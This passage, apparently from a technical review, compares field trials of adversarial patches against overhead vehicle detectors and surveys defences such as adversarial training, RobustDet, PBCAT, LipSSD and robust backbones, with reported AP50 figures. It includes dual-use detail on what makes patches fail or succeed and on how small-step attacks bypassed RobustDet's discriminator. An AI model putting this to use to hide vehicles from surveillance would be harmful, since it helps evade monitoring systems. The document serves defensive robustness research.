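Height probably explains much of the gap between the first two trials. With the same camera, Du's roof patch seen from 40 metres would look about three times as wide as the Jeep's patch seen from 122 metres. If the desert drone had the 84-degree field of view that Shrestha's team simulated, one pixel would cover roughly 11 centimetres from 122 metres, and the Jeep's patch would be about 11 pixels wide. The smaller digital patch was 160 pixels wide, so almost all its detail would have been lost. From 30 metres the printed patch would be about 43 pixels wide, which fits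 the RAND report's finding that patches had some effect up to roughly that height.

Height cannot explain the negative result with the model vehicles, because the views of them matched those from about the same height as in Du's side-street trial. The decal was much more restricted than Du's patches. It had to resemble an ordinary cargo marking and work on many vehicles, and the software could adjust only 1,386 values instead of 196,608. In a simulation with a smaller patch, the full set of restrictions cut success against a segmentation model from 4.2% to 0.1%.

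The choice of detector matters too. In simulation, the adversarial decal made RetinaNet miss 5.1% of the vehicles it had detected without a decal, compared with 3.4% for an ordinary decal of the same size. At a true rate of 5.1%, the adversarial decal would fail 21 times in a row about one time in three, so its failure in the physical test provides little evidence about whether printing weakened the attack.

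The measures of success also differ. An average score can fall considerably while the detector still reports every car, as may have happened with the white car in the car park. A test that looks only for false objects on a patch could miss a modest fall in the Jeep's score. But these differences explain only part of the disagreement, because in the side street the roof patches cut scores by about two thirds or more, enough to take most cars below a threshold of 0.5.

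### Is the threat overstated?

Hartnett and colleagues call their physical attacks "entirely ineffective" and conclude that the real-world threat "may be overstated", though they accept that better attacks might change the result. Du and colleagues call physical attacks "a realistic threat", but their evidence is limited to an attacker who knows the detector, has photographs of the site and faces a camera no more than 60 metres up.

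Zhang and colleagues go beyond the desert trial's findings and argue that patches would have to be at least as large as football fields to work at operational distances, such as when an aircraft at 25,000 feet looks at a target 250 kilometres away. But the required size depends on the lens as well as the distance, because a long lens that puts enough pixels on a vehicle to recognise it also puts more pixels on the patch. Their argument is stronger for satellite images, in which Du's roof patch would cover only about 4 by 3 pixels.

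Their second argument concerns video. Suppose a patch hides a vehicle in 99% of frames. At 30 frames a second, the detector would still find it once every 3.3 seconds on average, which may be enough to follow it. The argument is a good reason to combine detections over time, but it depends on the failures being spread fairly evenly. Neighbouring frames look almost alike, so a patch might work for a minute and then fail for several seconds when the car turns. Combining detections also doesn't help an operator who takes a single photograph.

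The RAND report also lists the knowledge an attacker needs as an obstacle, but its own digital test suggests that this obstacle is smaller than it sounds. An attacker with full knowledge of a CIFAR-10 classifier cut its accuracy from 73% to 8%, and one who knew neither its architecture nor its training data still cut it to 18%. Because the test used a small classifier and a digital attack, the result may not carry over to a printed patch and an overhead detector.

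The strongest practical objection to patch attacks is that an attacker could use camouflage or a decoy instead. Hartnett and colleagues argue that an adversarial patch is a serious threat only if it works at least about as well as these simpler methods, but they did not compare patches with either one. A cover over a car can hide it from both people and software, while a bright patch may attract a person's attention. A patch could still be useful where people see only what the software reports, or where the object is too large to cover easily.

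The desert trial is good evidence that a patch that works digitally can fail completely when viewed from a drone, but it is weak evidence about what a capable attacker could do, because the patches were poorly prepared for changes in size and some of the detectors barely worked. None of these trials shows a printed patch hiding a vehicle from 122 metres or from a satellite. Du's results make the threat credible for low cameras, but showing that it extends to satellites would need a new trial.

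### What the small samples leave open

A field trial tests the printer, paper, light, lens and placement together, including errors that nobody thought to simulate. This kind of trial revealed the weakness of Du's ground strips. A digital test is better for separating causes, because researchers can change only the pattern.

A field trial with many frames can look more conclusive than it is. The 4,699 side-street frames with patterns amount to just over three minutes of video at 25 frames a second, and the 1,084 from the car park to 43 seconds. Together they show only three cars at two sites. More frames of the same cars would provide little evidence about other cars, roofs or camera angles.

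A more informative trial would photograph an adversarial patch, a random patch of the same size and a bare roof in quick succession, on many vehicles and from several heights. It would report how often the detector missed the vehicle at a fixed threshold and how far the scores fell. It would also include defended detectors. Wang and colleagues tested their ARMOR defence with printed patches, but none of the four trials compared here used an adversarially trained detector, so they cannot show whether such training would help against a patch on a real roof.

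## Adversarial training for detectors, and tests of whether it works

Most of the evidence on adversarially training detectors comes from ordinary photographs, especially PASCAL VOC, a dataset of everyday scenes with 20 object classes. Many experiments use SSD, an early one-stage detector that works on images shrunk to 300 by 300 pixels. A detector can fail in several ways, so the developer has to decide which failure the training attacks should try to cause. Three papers published between 2019 and 2022 each proposed a different method for this. Another team retested the three methods with a slightly different attack and found that two were no better than the plainest form of adversarial training and the third gave no protection.

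### Two losses and one perturbation

A detector's loss has a classification term and a box-regression term for every object. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, write it for an image with K labelled objects as

$$L_d = \sum_{i=1}^{K} l_{cls}(\hat{y}_i, y_i) + \sum_{i=1}^{K} l_{reg}(\hat{b}_i, b_i)$$

Here y_i and b_i are the correct class and box of object i, and the hatted versions are the detector's predictions. The first term grows as the class prediction gets worse, and the second grows as the predicted box moves away from the correct one. In practice, the classification loss also covers candidate boxes on empty background, which the detector should reject.

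An attacker adds one perturbation to the whole image, and each pixel can have only one value. If brightening a pixel makes the class prediction worse but the box more accurate, no value of that pixel maximises both losses. Suppose an image contains a car and a truck, and the attacker can change only two pixels, each by up to 8. The table gives invented figures for how much each loss rises when a pixel's value goes up by one.

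| Loss | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Car, class | +0.05 | +0.01 |
| Car, box | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| Truck, class | +0.02 | −0.04 |
| Truck, box | −0.01 | +0.03 |

The sum of the two class losses rises by 0.07 per unit of pixel 1 and falls by 0.03 per unit of pixel 2. An attacker who wants wrong classes therefore raises pixel 1 by 8 and lowers pixel 2 by 8. If the effects stay proportional, this raises the class losses by 0.80 but lowers the box losses by 0.64. An attacker who wants misplaced boxes makes the opposite changes to both pixels.

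An attacker who targets the sum of all four losses raises both pixels and increases the sum by 0.48, with 0.32 from the class losses and 0.16 from the box losses. This is the largest possible increase in the sum, but an attack on the class losses alone or the box losses alone would raise those losses far more. The truck's class loss falls by 0.16, so the attack makes the truck easier to recognise.

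### Choosing the stronger of two attacks

In *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (2019), Zhang and Wang looked for conflict between the classification and box losses in SSD. The gradients of the two losses had some directions in common but often pointed in different ones, and they differed in size. An attack on either loss damaged both predictions, because the class and box branches share a backbone.

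Their training method attacks the class loss and the box loss separately. For each image, it picks a random starting point within the budget and takes one step of size ε in the direction that raises the class loss. It then returns to the same starting point and takes one step that raises the box loss. The method calculates the full detection loss for both attacked versions, keeps the one with the higher loss and updates the model on it. It makes this choice for the whole image, although Li and colleagues later described the method as taking the larger of the two losses for each object.

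In the two-pixel example, the class attack changes the total loss by +0.16 and the box attack by −0.16, so the method would train on the class attack. The joint attack would raise the total by 0.48. In principle, the joint attack can always raise the total at least as much as either single attack, because it can use any perturbation within the budget. Zhang and Wang accepted a somewhat weaker attack so that each training example would target only one of the two losses.

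On PASCAL VOC with ε = 8, an ordinary SSD scored an AP50 of 72.1% on clean images and 1.5% under an attack on the class loss. Zhang and Wang's method scored 48.0% and 29.1%. Training on the joint loss scored lower on both, at 38.7% and 18.3%, which seemed to confirm that combining the two aims was harmful.

### Giving each class an equal share

*Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (Chen, Kung and Chen, 2021) describes a problem with summing the loss over objects. One object with a very large loss, or a class with many objects, can dominate the sum. The attack then concentrates on those objects and leaves others in the same image nearly untouched, so the detector is barely trained to resist attacks on those others.

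Their attack first caps the class loss and the box loss of each object at a fixed value β, which they set to 6. It then averages the capped losses within each class, and finally averages over the C classes in the image:

$$L' = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{j \in c}\left[\min(l_{cls,j},\beta) + \min(l_{reg,j},\beta)\right]$$

Here n_c is the number of candidate boxes that match objects of class c. Suppose a picture contains 19 cars and one bus, with one matching box each. The bus has 5% of the weight in a plain average and 50% in the class-weighted version, where each car has about 2.6%. The weights affect only how the attack is made, and the model learns from the attacked image with its usual loss. The method looks well suited to overhead scenes, where one class can outnumber another many times over, but Chen and colleagues tested it only on everyday photographs.

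They also reduced the computation needed for adversarial training to about that of ordinary training, using a method called free adversarial training. One backward pass can give the gradient for both the pixels and the parameters, so the method updates both at once. It uses each batch of images four times in a row so that the perturbation can build up.

The gains from class weighting were small. On PASCAL VOC, it scored 51.3% on clean images and 22.4% under a ten-step attack on the class loss, compared with 46.6% and 22.1% for Zhang and Wang's method. A simpler version that capped the losses of individual objects but did not weight the classes scored slightly higher both on clean images and under attack. On COCO, where images contain more classes, class weighting scored 14.2% under attack, compared with 13.0% for Zhang and Wang's method, and accuracy on clean images was almost equal.

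The figures for Zhang and Wang's method come from a new implementation, because the original code was not available and the 2019 paper left out some training details. Zhang and Wang reported 29.1% under a class attack, seven points more than the new version achieved. The two tests may have differed in the attack as well as the training, but this gap is much larger than the gain from either team's refinements in the 2021 comparison.

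### Separate filters for attacked images

Dong, Wei and Lin (2022), in *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*, attributed the drop in clean accuracy to a different conflict, between learning from clean images and learning from attacked ones. When they trained an adversarially trained SSD a little further on clean images, its loss on most attacked images rose, and training on attacked images raised its loss on clean ones. In the network's first layers, the gradients from the two kinds of image sometimes pointed in opposite directions, so an update that improved detection on one kind worsened it on the other.

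Their detector, RobustDet, therefore has several sets of filters (the small grids of weights that a network slides over an image) and mixes them differently for each picture. A second network, called the discriminator, first looks at the image and outputs a list of weights π_1 to π_M that add up to one. The detector then builds its filters as a weighted average:

$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \pi_i\,\theta_i$$

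RobustDet blends the sets of filters according to their weights, so if the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, the first set has most of the influence. During training, the discriminator learns to give similar weights to two clean images or two attacked ones, and different weights to a clean image and an attacked one. Another version of RobustDet was also trained to reconstruct the clean image from its internal features, which was meant to make those features less sensitive to the attack.

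The reported results were far better than those of earlier methods. RobustDet scored 75.4% on clean VOC images, only 2.1 points below an ordinary SSD, and 41.5% under an attack on the class loss. The version with reconstruction reached 45.9% under attack. Dong and colleagues knew that an attacker might target the discriminator. Their training for it raised the score under attack from 37.3% to 41.5%, but they measured this with the same kind of attack as before.

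### The same defences under smaller steps

Li and colleagues tested all three methods on PASCAL VOC with ε = 8 and 20 steps of PGD. The main change was a smaller step size, which moved each pixel by a quarter of the budget, or 2 on the scale of 0 to 255, instead of the full budget used in the earlier papers. For RobustDet, they used the code and trained model that Dong's team released. They trained the other two methods themselves, along with a plain version that attacks the joint loss. The table gives AP50 in per cent.

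| Detector and training | Clean | Class attack | Box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, ordinary | 76.2 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| SSD, plain adversarial training | 54.8 | 20.7 | 37.7 |
| SSD, method of Zhang and Wang | 55.3 | 19.6 | 38.1 |
| SSD, method of Chen and colleagues | 54.2 | 21.0 | 38.5 |
| SSD, RobustDet | 75.4 | 0.7 | 3.9 |
| Faster R-CNN, ordinary | 80.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Faster R-CNN, plain adversarial training | 58.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 |
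| Faster R-CNN, method of Zhang and Wang | 60.0 | 18.2 | 39.7 |
| Faster R-CNN, method of Chen and colleagues | 58.2 | 19.1 | 39.8 |

RobustDet fell from the claimed 41.5% to 0.7%, slightly below an SSD with no defence. The 2019 and 2021 methods kept some robustness, but scored within about 1.5 points of plain adversarial training in every column. In 2019, Zhang and Wang had reported a lead of about ten points for their method. But their plain adversarial training reached only 38.7% on clean images, compared with 54.8% for Li's, so the lead may have come mostly from a poorly tuned baseline.

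Large steps can make PGD overshoot the best change to a pixel. If a pixel starts at its original value and PGD moves it by 8 at a time within a budget of 8, the total change can only be −8, 0 or +8. If a change of +3 would raise the loss most, the attack alternates between 0 and +8 until it runs out of steps. With steps of 2, it moves to +2, then +4, and stays close to +3. The gradient is also less reliable for long steps, because it describes the loss only near the current image.

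Li and colleagues found that RobustDet's discriminator recognised only large perturbations, and that several small updates could get past it. After a first step of 2, the discriminator still treats the image as clean, so the detector keeps using the filters meant for clean images, which are easy to fool. Later steps can probably keep the discriminator's output unchanged, because the attack follows the gradient through the whole system, including the discriminator.

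This weakness in testing was already known for classifiers. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, named a fixed step size as one reason PGD can overestimate robustness, and warned against judging an attack by its number of steps. Among the standard settings they compared, a step of ε/4 was most often the strongest. They built AutoAttack to remove such choices, and it lowered the accuracy of 13 published models by more than ten percentage points.

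Li's team tried four step sizes on detectors and also found that ε/4 gave the strongest attack. They did not use AutoAttack itself because it is slow on detectors and parts of it work only on classifiers. The 19.0% for Faster R-CNN is therefore better read as an upper limit, because a stronger attack could lower it.

Plain adversarial training lowered Faster R-CNN's clean AP50 by 21.9 points, more than a quarter of its accuracy, and left it with less than a quarter of its original accuracy under a class attack. On COCO, with the budget halved to ε = 4, the clean score fell from 62.2% to 41.2%, and the detector scored 18.6% under attack. On the same dataset, Li and colleagues found that attacks on adversarially trained detectors mostly caused missed objects and false detections on background, and that small objects fared worst.

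Longer training brought only slight gains, but starting from a backbone that was already robust improved accuracy on both clean and attacked images. With such a backbone, free training matched ten-step PGD training with roughly a tenth of the computation. Free training that used each batch twice gave 75.7% on clean images and 25.7% under attack, while using each batch four times gave 69.7% and 32.2%. Using each batch six times lowered both figures.

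*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (August 2026) still repeats the original RobustDet results in its review of defences, describing RobustDet as more accurate than the two earlier methods on both clean and attacked images.

### Patches and faint noise together

All these methods train on faint noise over the whole image, but a physical attacker will use a visible printed pattern. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trains on both. For about half of the objects in each training image, it places a square patch at a random position near the middle of the object's box. The random position stops the detector from using the patch as a clue to where the box is. The method then divides the patch into 64 cells and keeps the 32 where the gradient is largest, since changes there affect the loss most. It changes pixel values in those cells by up to 64 and adds noise of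 up to 4 over the whole image. For a square box, the patch is 40% as wide as the box, and the selected cells cover 8% of the box's area.

The team trained three detectors on COCO and tested them on pictures of people. One attack put a patch on each person. The other two covered the person's clothes, one with a repeating pattern and one with a pattern resembling camouflage. The attacker knew everything about each detector. The table gives AP50 in per cent.

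| Detector | Training | Patch | Repeating pattern | Camouflage pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ordinary | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | whole-image noise | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |
| FCOS | ordinary | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| FCOS | whole-image noise | 29.9 | 30.1 | 17.7 |
| FCOS | PBCAT | 58.0 | 55.1 | 26.0 |
| DN-DETR | ordinary | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
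| DN-DETR | whole-image noise | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| DN-DETR | PBCAT | 56.3 | 16.8 | 56.8 |

Wang and colleagues expected noise training to help little against patches, but in these results its effect varied by detector. It helped Faster R-CNN against all three patterns, but it made FCOS, a one-stage detector, much worse against patches and did nothing for DN-DETR, a relative of DETR, against patterned clothes. A developer therefore cannot assume that robustness to noise will carry over to a printed pattern, even if it did for another detector. PBCAT did better than noise training in all nine comparisons.

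Faster R-CNN trained only on square patches scored 35.4% against patches, slightly less than with ordinary training, and under 2% against the clothes. Adding the faint noise to training raised the score against patches to 72.8%, and choosing cells by gradient raised it further to 77.6%. Doubling the patches' width without adding the noise lowered accuracy under all three attacks, perhaps because such large patches hid too much of the object for the detector to learn from it.

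On clean pictures of people, PBCAT lowered Faster R-CNN's score from 96.2% to 95.4% on one dataset and raised it from 86.4% to 92.5% on the other. Because these scores are so high, they are weak evidence of how PBCAT would affect the detection of cars a few pixels wide in clean images. The gain was more modest against small patches on all 80 classes of COCO. The appendix to *PBCAT* reports that Faster R-CNN scored 37.8% with the new method, 30.7% with noise training and 18.4% with ordinary training. Training took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, ten hours more than noise training. PBCAT also needs an adversarially trained backbone to start from, and the team knew of none for the YOLO models.

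The method would need changes for satellite images. A car of 15 by 6 pixels would get a patch less than 5 pixels wide, with only about 21 pixels to divide into 64 cells. Enlarging the image would add pixels but no detail. When PBCAT treated each pixel as its own cell, Faster R-CNN's score against the repeating pattern fell from 60.2% to 20.4%, though the score against camouflage rose slightly. Larger vehicles in low drone footage would not have this problem.

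Almost all the tests were digital. Li, Zhu and colleagues argue that this is sufficient because printed patterns usually work less well than digital ones. The field trials from above mostly support this, but the patterns ranked in a different order there, so a digital test can still mislead someone choosing between defences. The physical evidence for PBCAT is four videos of people in patterned clothes, in which the detector found the people in most frames.

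Two studies also suggest that training on patches protects best against the patches used in training. *AdROD* (2026) tested two adversarially trained detectors on stop signs under semi-transparent patterns. The detector trained on patches for people did noticeably worse than the other, which the researchers attribute to the change in both object and pattern. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) alternated between designing patches against a YOLOv10 detector and training the detector to resist them. Later patches worked better against other detectors than earlier ones, and adversarial training alone did not give adequate protection.

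### Limiting how far the output can move

A developer can also limit the detector's sensitivity without showing it any attacks. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, rebuilt SSD so that a small change to the image can cause only a limited change in most of the network. The measure they use is the Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which a network g can magnify a change δ in its input:

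$$\|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\|_2 \le L\,\|\delta\|_2$$

The double bars with a 2 stand for the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. For ten layers, this bound is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, if each layer can double a change, and 1 if each layer has a constant of 1.

A layer can meet this limit by shrinking everything, but then useful signals fade too. LipSSD therefore adjusts the filters so that they stretch signals by a factor close to 1 in every direction. It treats the filters as a matrix M and repeatedly applies

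$$M_{t+1} = \tfrac{3}{2}M_t - \tfrac{1}{2}M_t M_t^{\top} M_t$$

Each round turns a stretch factor s into 1.5s − 0.5s³, so a factor of 0.8 becomes 0.944 after one round and 0.995 after two. The team also replaced the usual activation function, which sets negative values to zero, with one that sorts values within small groups and so preserves their size.

The bound does not cover the branch that predicts boxes, which Lébé and colleagues left unconstrained because they were unsure how well a constrained one could predict coordinates. LipSSD therefore does not guarantee that a given detection will survive an attack, and the evidence for its robustness is experimental, as it is for adversarial training. The table gives AP50 in per cent under an attack on the class loss and under another meant to make objects vanish.

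| Images and ℓ2 budget | Detector | Clean | Class attack | Vanishing attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC, 3 | SSD | 78.7 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| PASCAL VOC, 3 | LipSSD | 56.6 | 16.6 | 37.4 |
| KITTI street scenes, 1 | SSD | 79.8 | 22.9 | 32.7 |
| KITTI street scenes, 1 | LipSSD | 76.8 | 65.3 | 75.9 |
| LARD runways, 1 | SSD | 95.1 | 2.6 | 16.0 |
| LARD runways, 1 | LipSSD | 94.8 | 22.4 | 47.7 |

These scores are not comparable with those at ε = 8, because the ℓ2 budget limits the total change to the image, not the change to each pixel. The team measures this budget with pixel values between 0 and 1. Spread evenly over a 300 × 300 pixel VOC image, a budget of 3 changes each colour value by about 1.5 on the 0–255 scale. Changing every value by 8 would need a budget of about 16. The attacker can also concentrate the change, but a budget of 3 can turn only three black pixels white.

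On VOC, LipSSD lost 22.1 points of clean accuracy, about as much as Faster R-CNN lost through adversarial training. A version with a looser constraint scored 65.1% on clean images but only 7.4% under the class attack. The team then trained this version with Zhang and Wang's method and compared it with an ordinary SSD trained the same way. At an attack budget of 5, the looser LipSSD did slightly worse than the SSD against the two attacks used in training, scoring 13.2% under the class attack compared with the SSD's 16.8%. It did better against all four other attacks, by up to 15 points, so the constraint seems to help most against attacks not used in training.

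LipSSD takes about twice as long to train as SSD but runs just as fast afterwards. It cannot start from an ordinary pretrained backbone, because those weights do not meet the constraint. This could be a serious drawback for overhead detectors, most of which start from pretrained models. Lébé and colleagues suggest that a constrained backbone pretrained on ImageNet might recover some of the accuracy lost on VOC.

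The runway images are the closest to overhead imagery. They come from flight simulators, show the ground from an approaching aircraft and usually contain one very small runway. LipSSD lost only 0.3 points of clean accuracy on them, but the dataset has a single class and about 57,000 training images. The attack budget was also tiny. Spread over an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, it equals about 0.14 per colour value. Even so, the class attack cut LipSSD's score from 94.8% to 22.4%.

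## Robust scene classifiers and how much of their robustness reaches a detector

A scene classifier gives one label to a whole tile, such as "airport", "forest" or "flood", and draws no boxes. Its robustness matters to detection because most detectors start from a backbone that was first trained to classify images. On ordinary photographs, a detector built on a backbone that withstands attacks inherits some of that resistance, as long as the developer avoids overwriting the robust features while training the detector. Nobody appears to have tested this with a backbone made robust on overhead images.

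### Adversarial training on whole tiles

Ordinary scene classifiers have almost no resistance to a strong attack. Mei and colleagues ran AutoAttack on classifiers trained on AID, a collection of 10,000 aerial images in 30 classes, and every classifier's accuracy fell below 0.05%. *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) credits an earlier team with the first adversarial training of scene classifiers. The training made the classifiers much more resistant, but the team tested them only against a single-step attack, which is far weaker than PGD.

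*Reconstruction-Assisted and Distance-Optimized Adversarial Training* (2023) adapts adversarial training to overhead scenes, where networks overfit because labelled tiles are scarce, and where tiles from different classes can look very alike. The method pushes the features of different classes further apart, so that a perturbation has to move an image's features further to change its label. It also uses a second network to remove the perturbation from attacked images, which gives the classifier better examples to learn from. In tests on AID and UC Merced (2,100 aerial images in 21 classes), it resisted several attacks and did better than other defences for scene classifiers.

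Kose and Zhou (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Aerial Disaster Recognition*, trained a ResNet-50 to sort aerial images into earthquake, fire, flood and normal scenes. They used 800 training and 100 test images per class. For adversarial training, half of the images were clean and half carried PGD noise. The table gives accuracy in per cent under 20 steps of PGD, using whichever tested step size was closest to a quarter of the budget.

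| Budget ε | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| no attack | 93.25 | 91.0 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 84.2 |
| 8 | 26.0 | 81.5 |
| 16 | 23.25 | 76.5 |

Across all 45 combinations of budget, step size and number of steps, the ordinary classifier's accuracy fell as low as 21%, while the adversarially trained one never fell below 75%. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images by only about two points, but the attack may have been too weak to be a good test of robustness. With four equally common classes, guessing gives 25%, and an attacker with full knowledge of an undefended classifier should push its accuracy to nearly zero, as AutoAttack did on AID. Here, raising the budget from 4 to 16 lowered the ordinary classifier's accuracy by less than five points, so something other than the budget was probably limiting the attack. The 75% is therefore best read as an upper limit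 on the adversarially trained classifier's worst-case accuracy.

The test set also has only 400 images, so each one counts for 0.25 points, and sampling error alone is about 4 points either way at 75% accuracy. Some reported accuracies, such as 85.1%, are impossible for a single test on 400 images. They may be averages over several of the models that Kose and Zhou trained.

### Moving patch robustness between datasets

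Adversarial training is slow, and a developer would rather not repeat it for every new set of images. Rogannagari and Islam (2025), in *MTFM*, tried to pass robustness from one classifier to another. They first trained two "teacher" networks on a large source dataset, one normally and one on PGD noise. A "student" network then learned to classify the tiles of a different dataset while imitating the features of both teachers. Its loss is

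$$L = 0.2\,L_{CE} + \lambda_{nat}\left[1-\cos(s,t_{nat})\right] + \lambda_{adv}\left[1-\cos(s,t_{adv})\right]$$

L_CE is the usual classification loss, s is the student's feature vector, and t_nat and t_adv are the feature vectors of the normal and robust teachers. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, so each bracket measures how far the student is from one teacher. Each weight λ is proportional to its bracket. If the student's distance is 0.3 from the normal teacher and 0.1 from the robust one, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, so training puts more weight on the teacher the student imitates less well.

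The source datasets were PatternNet, with over 30,000 aerial images, and EuroSAT, with 27,000 satellite images. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a ResNet-50 on AID. The patch is 64 by 64 pixels and covers about 8% of the 224 by 224 image.

| Training | Clean | With patch |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 91.7 | 4.0 |
| PGD noise on AID itself | 84.9 | 45.9 |
| robust PatternNet model, fine-tuned on AID | 78.1 | 69.3 |
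| two teachers from PatternNet | 88.2 | 77.0 |
| robust EuroSAT model, fine-tuned on AID | 88.0 | 81.5 |
| two teachers from EuroSAT | 90.0 | 76.7 |

The two-teacher method gave better clean accuracy than fine-tuning from either source, but fine-tuning the EuroSAT model gave the best result against the patch. Adversarial training on AID took 314 seconds per pass through the data, compared with about 80 for the two-teacher method and 40 to 50 for fine-tuning.

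The gains in the last column are partly an artefact of the test. Rogannagari and Islam designed the patches on the ordinary classifier and then applied them to all the others, so only the ordinary classifier faced patches made specifically for it. A classifier that started from PatternNet without adversarial training might also have resisted the patches somewhat, but the comparison does not include one. An attacker who designed patches against the defended classifiers would probably do better.

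### Why a detector keeps less

A scene classifier can still label a tile correctly after losing much of the evidence in it. A ResNet averages its features over the whole image before it assigns a label, so if an attacker corrupts the features of every parked aircraft, the runways and terminal may still make "airport" the most likely label. A detector, however, has to detect each aircraft from the features at and around it.

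It also makes far more decisions. SSD scores 8,732 candidate boxes in each image, nearly all of them on background. Suppose a tile contains 67 cars, each matched by one candidate box, and the detector still finds 54 of them under attack. If the attack also lifts 0.5% of the background boxes above the confidence threshold, the detector reports 43 cars that do not exist. It has then judged more than 99% of the candidate boxes correctly, yet its recall is 81% and its precision only 56%. (Non-maximum suppression would remove some of the false boxes, though only where they overlap.)

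Scene classifiers cannot make this kind of error, because every tile gets exactly one label and "nothing here" is usually not a separate decision. They also cannot misplace a box, because they don't draw any. A detector that guesses scores almost zero, whereas guessing scored 25% in the disaster test.

On ordinary photographs, the robust ImageNet classifiers in Bunzel's comparison kept on average 64% of their clean accuracy under attack at ε = 4. The Faster R-CNN that Li and colleagues adversarially trained on COCO from an ordinary backbone kept 45% of its clean AP50 at the same budget. These figures give only a rough idea of the gap between classifiers and detectors, because accuracy and AP50 are different measures and the attacks differed.

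### Starting from a robust backbone

Li and colleagues also measured directly how much a classifier's robustness helps a detector. The earlier defences they had re-tested all began with an ordinary backbone and used adversarial training only on the detection dataset. Adversarial training needs a lot of data, and PASCAL VOC has only 16,551 training images, compared with 1.28 million in ImageNet. They instead started from a ResNet-50 already adversarially trained on ImageNet.

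The weights came from Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* They found that robust backbones generally give detectors a higher AP on clean photographs, but they did not attack the detectors.

The developer loads the robust backbone, then trains the whole detector with free adversarial training. The learning rate, which scales the size of each parameter update, is ten times lower for the backbone than for the rest of the detector. This helps preserve the backbone's useful features while the detection head learns from scratch. The table gives AP50 in per cent on PASCAL VOC at ε = 8, with plain adversarial training in every row.

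| Detector | Backbone at the start | Clean | Class attack | Box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | ordinary | 54.8 | 20.7 | 37.7 |
| SSD | robust | 58.2 | 25.2 | 44.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | ordinary | 58.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | robust | 69.7 | 32.2 | 51.8 |

Both scores rose, which is unusual for a change meant to improve robustness. An undefended Faster R-CNN scores 80.4% on clean images, so the recipe roughly halved the drop in clean score caused by adversarial training, from 21.9 points to 10.7. Li and colleagues attribute Faster R-CNN's larger gain to its higher input resolution. The backbone mattered much more than the choice of training attack. Combining the recipe with the training attacks of Zhang and Wang or of Chen and colleagues changed the scores under attack by at most 2.5 points.

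The detector is still far from safe. Its accuracy under the class attack is 60% lower than that of an undefended detector on clean images.

### Which part of the recipe does the work

The team changed the ingredients one at a time on Faster R-CNN. SGD (stochastic gradient descent) updates all parameters in a group with one learning rate, while AdamW adapts the update step for each parameter.

| Backbone at the start | Optimiser | Backbone learning rate | Clean | Class attack |
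|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary, from ImageNet | SGD | full | 44.6 | 15.7 |
| ordinary, from a finished VOC detector | SGD | full | 58.5 | 19.0 |
| robust, from ImageNet | SGD | full | 64.7 | 29.0 |
| robust, from ImageNet | SGD | one tenth | 67.9 | 31.1 |
| robust, from ImageNet | AdamW | full | 54.2 | 21.2 |
| robust, from ImageNet | AdamW | zero (frozen) | 64.5 | 30.0 |
| robust, from ImageNet | AdamW | one tenth | 69.7 | 32.2 |

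Of the 13.2 points gained under attack, 10 come from changing the backbone alone. The lower learning rate and the optimiser add the rest. With AdamW at the full learning rate, however, the score under attack drops to 21.2%, hardly better than with an ordinary backbone, even though the detector is trained on attacked images throughout. The exact reduction matters less, as any rate from a hundredth to a tenth of the full rate gave between 30.8% and 32.2%.

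The frozen backbone gives the clearest evidence that most of the useful robustness came from classification. It learned nothing about detection, yet the detector still scored 30.0% under attack. Training on the detection dataset mainly taught the other layers to use that robustness. A detector without a robust backbone did much worse, even with ten times as much adversarial training.

More robust classifiers also made more robust detectors. Li and colleagues compared two versions of ConvNeXt-T, a newer backbone, adversarially trained on ImageNet in different ways. The first kept 44.4% accuracy under AutoAttack and the second 48.8%. On COCO at ε = 4, replacing the first with the second raised the AP50 of three different detectors under the class attack by 2.2 to 3.1 points, or about 0.5 to 0.7 points for each point of accuracy the backbone gained. The type of detector made little difference,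 as Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DN-DETR all scored about 32% with the more robust ConvNeXt-T.

Li and colleagues suggest that each layer can amplify a perturbation, so it is best to suppress it early. In a small test, they adversarially trained only one half of a ResNet-50 ImageNet classifier and froze the other. Training the early layers gave 38.6% accuracy under attack, and training the later ones gave 9.9%. This fits their explanation, although the test did not involve a detector.

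### How a detector loses the robustness again

A robust backbone alone does not make a detector robust. *FROD* (Awais, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) put one into RetinaNet and trained the detector on clean VOC images in the usual way, which overwrote nearly all the robust features. Under ten steps of PGD at ε = 8, the detector scored 0.4%, compared with 0.01% for one with an ordinary backbone.

Two changes recovered much of the loss without using any attacked images: retraining at most one of the backbone's four blocks of layers, and letting the detector update its batch normalisation statistics. These are running averages that a network uses to rescale its features, and averages measured on ImageNet do not fit another dataset. The detector then scored 67.1% on clean images and 20.3% under attack, compared with 10.2% under attack with the old statistics. A final phase of single-step adversarial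 training, with a penalty for drifting from the original features, raised the score under attack to 25.2% and lowered the clean score to 64.8%. Training took about twice as long as usual.

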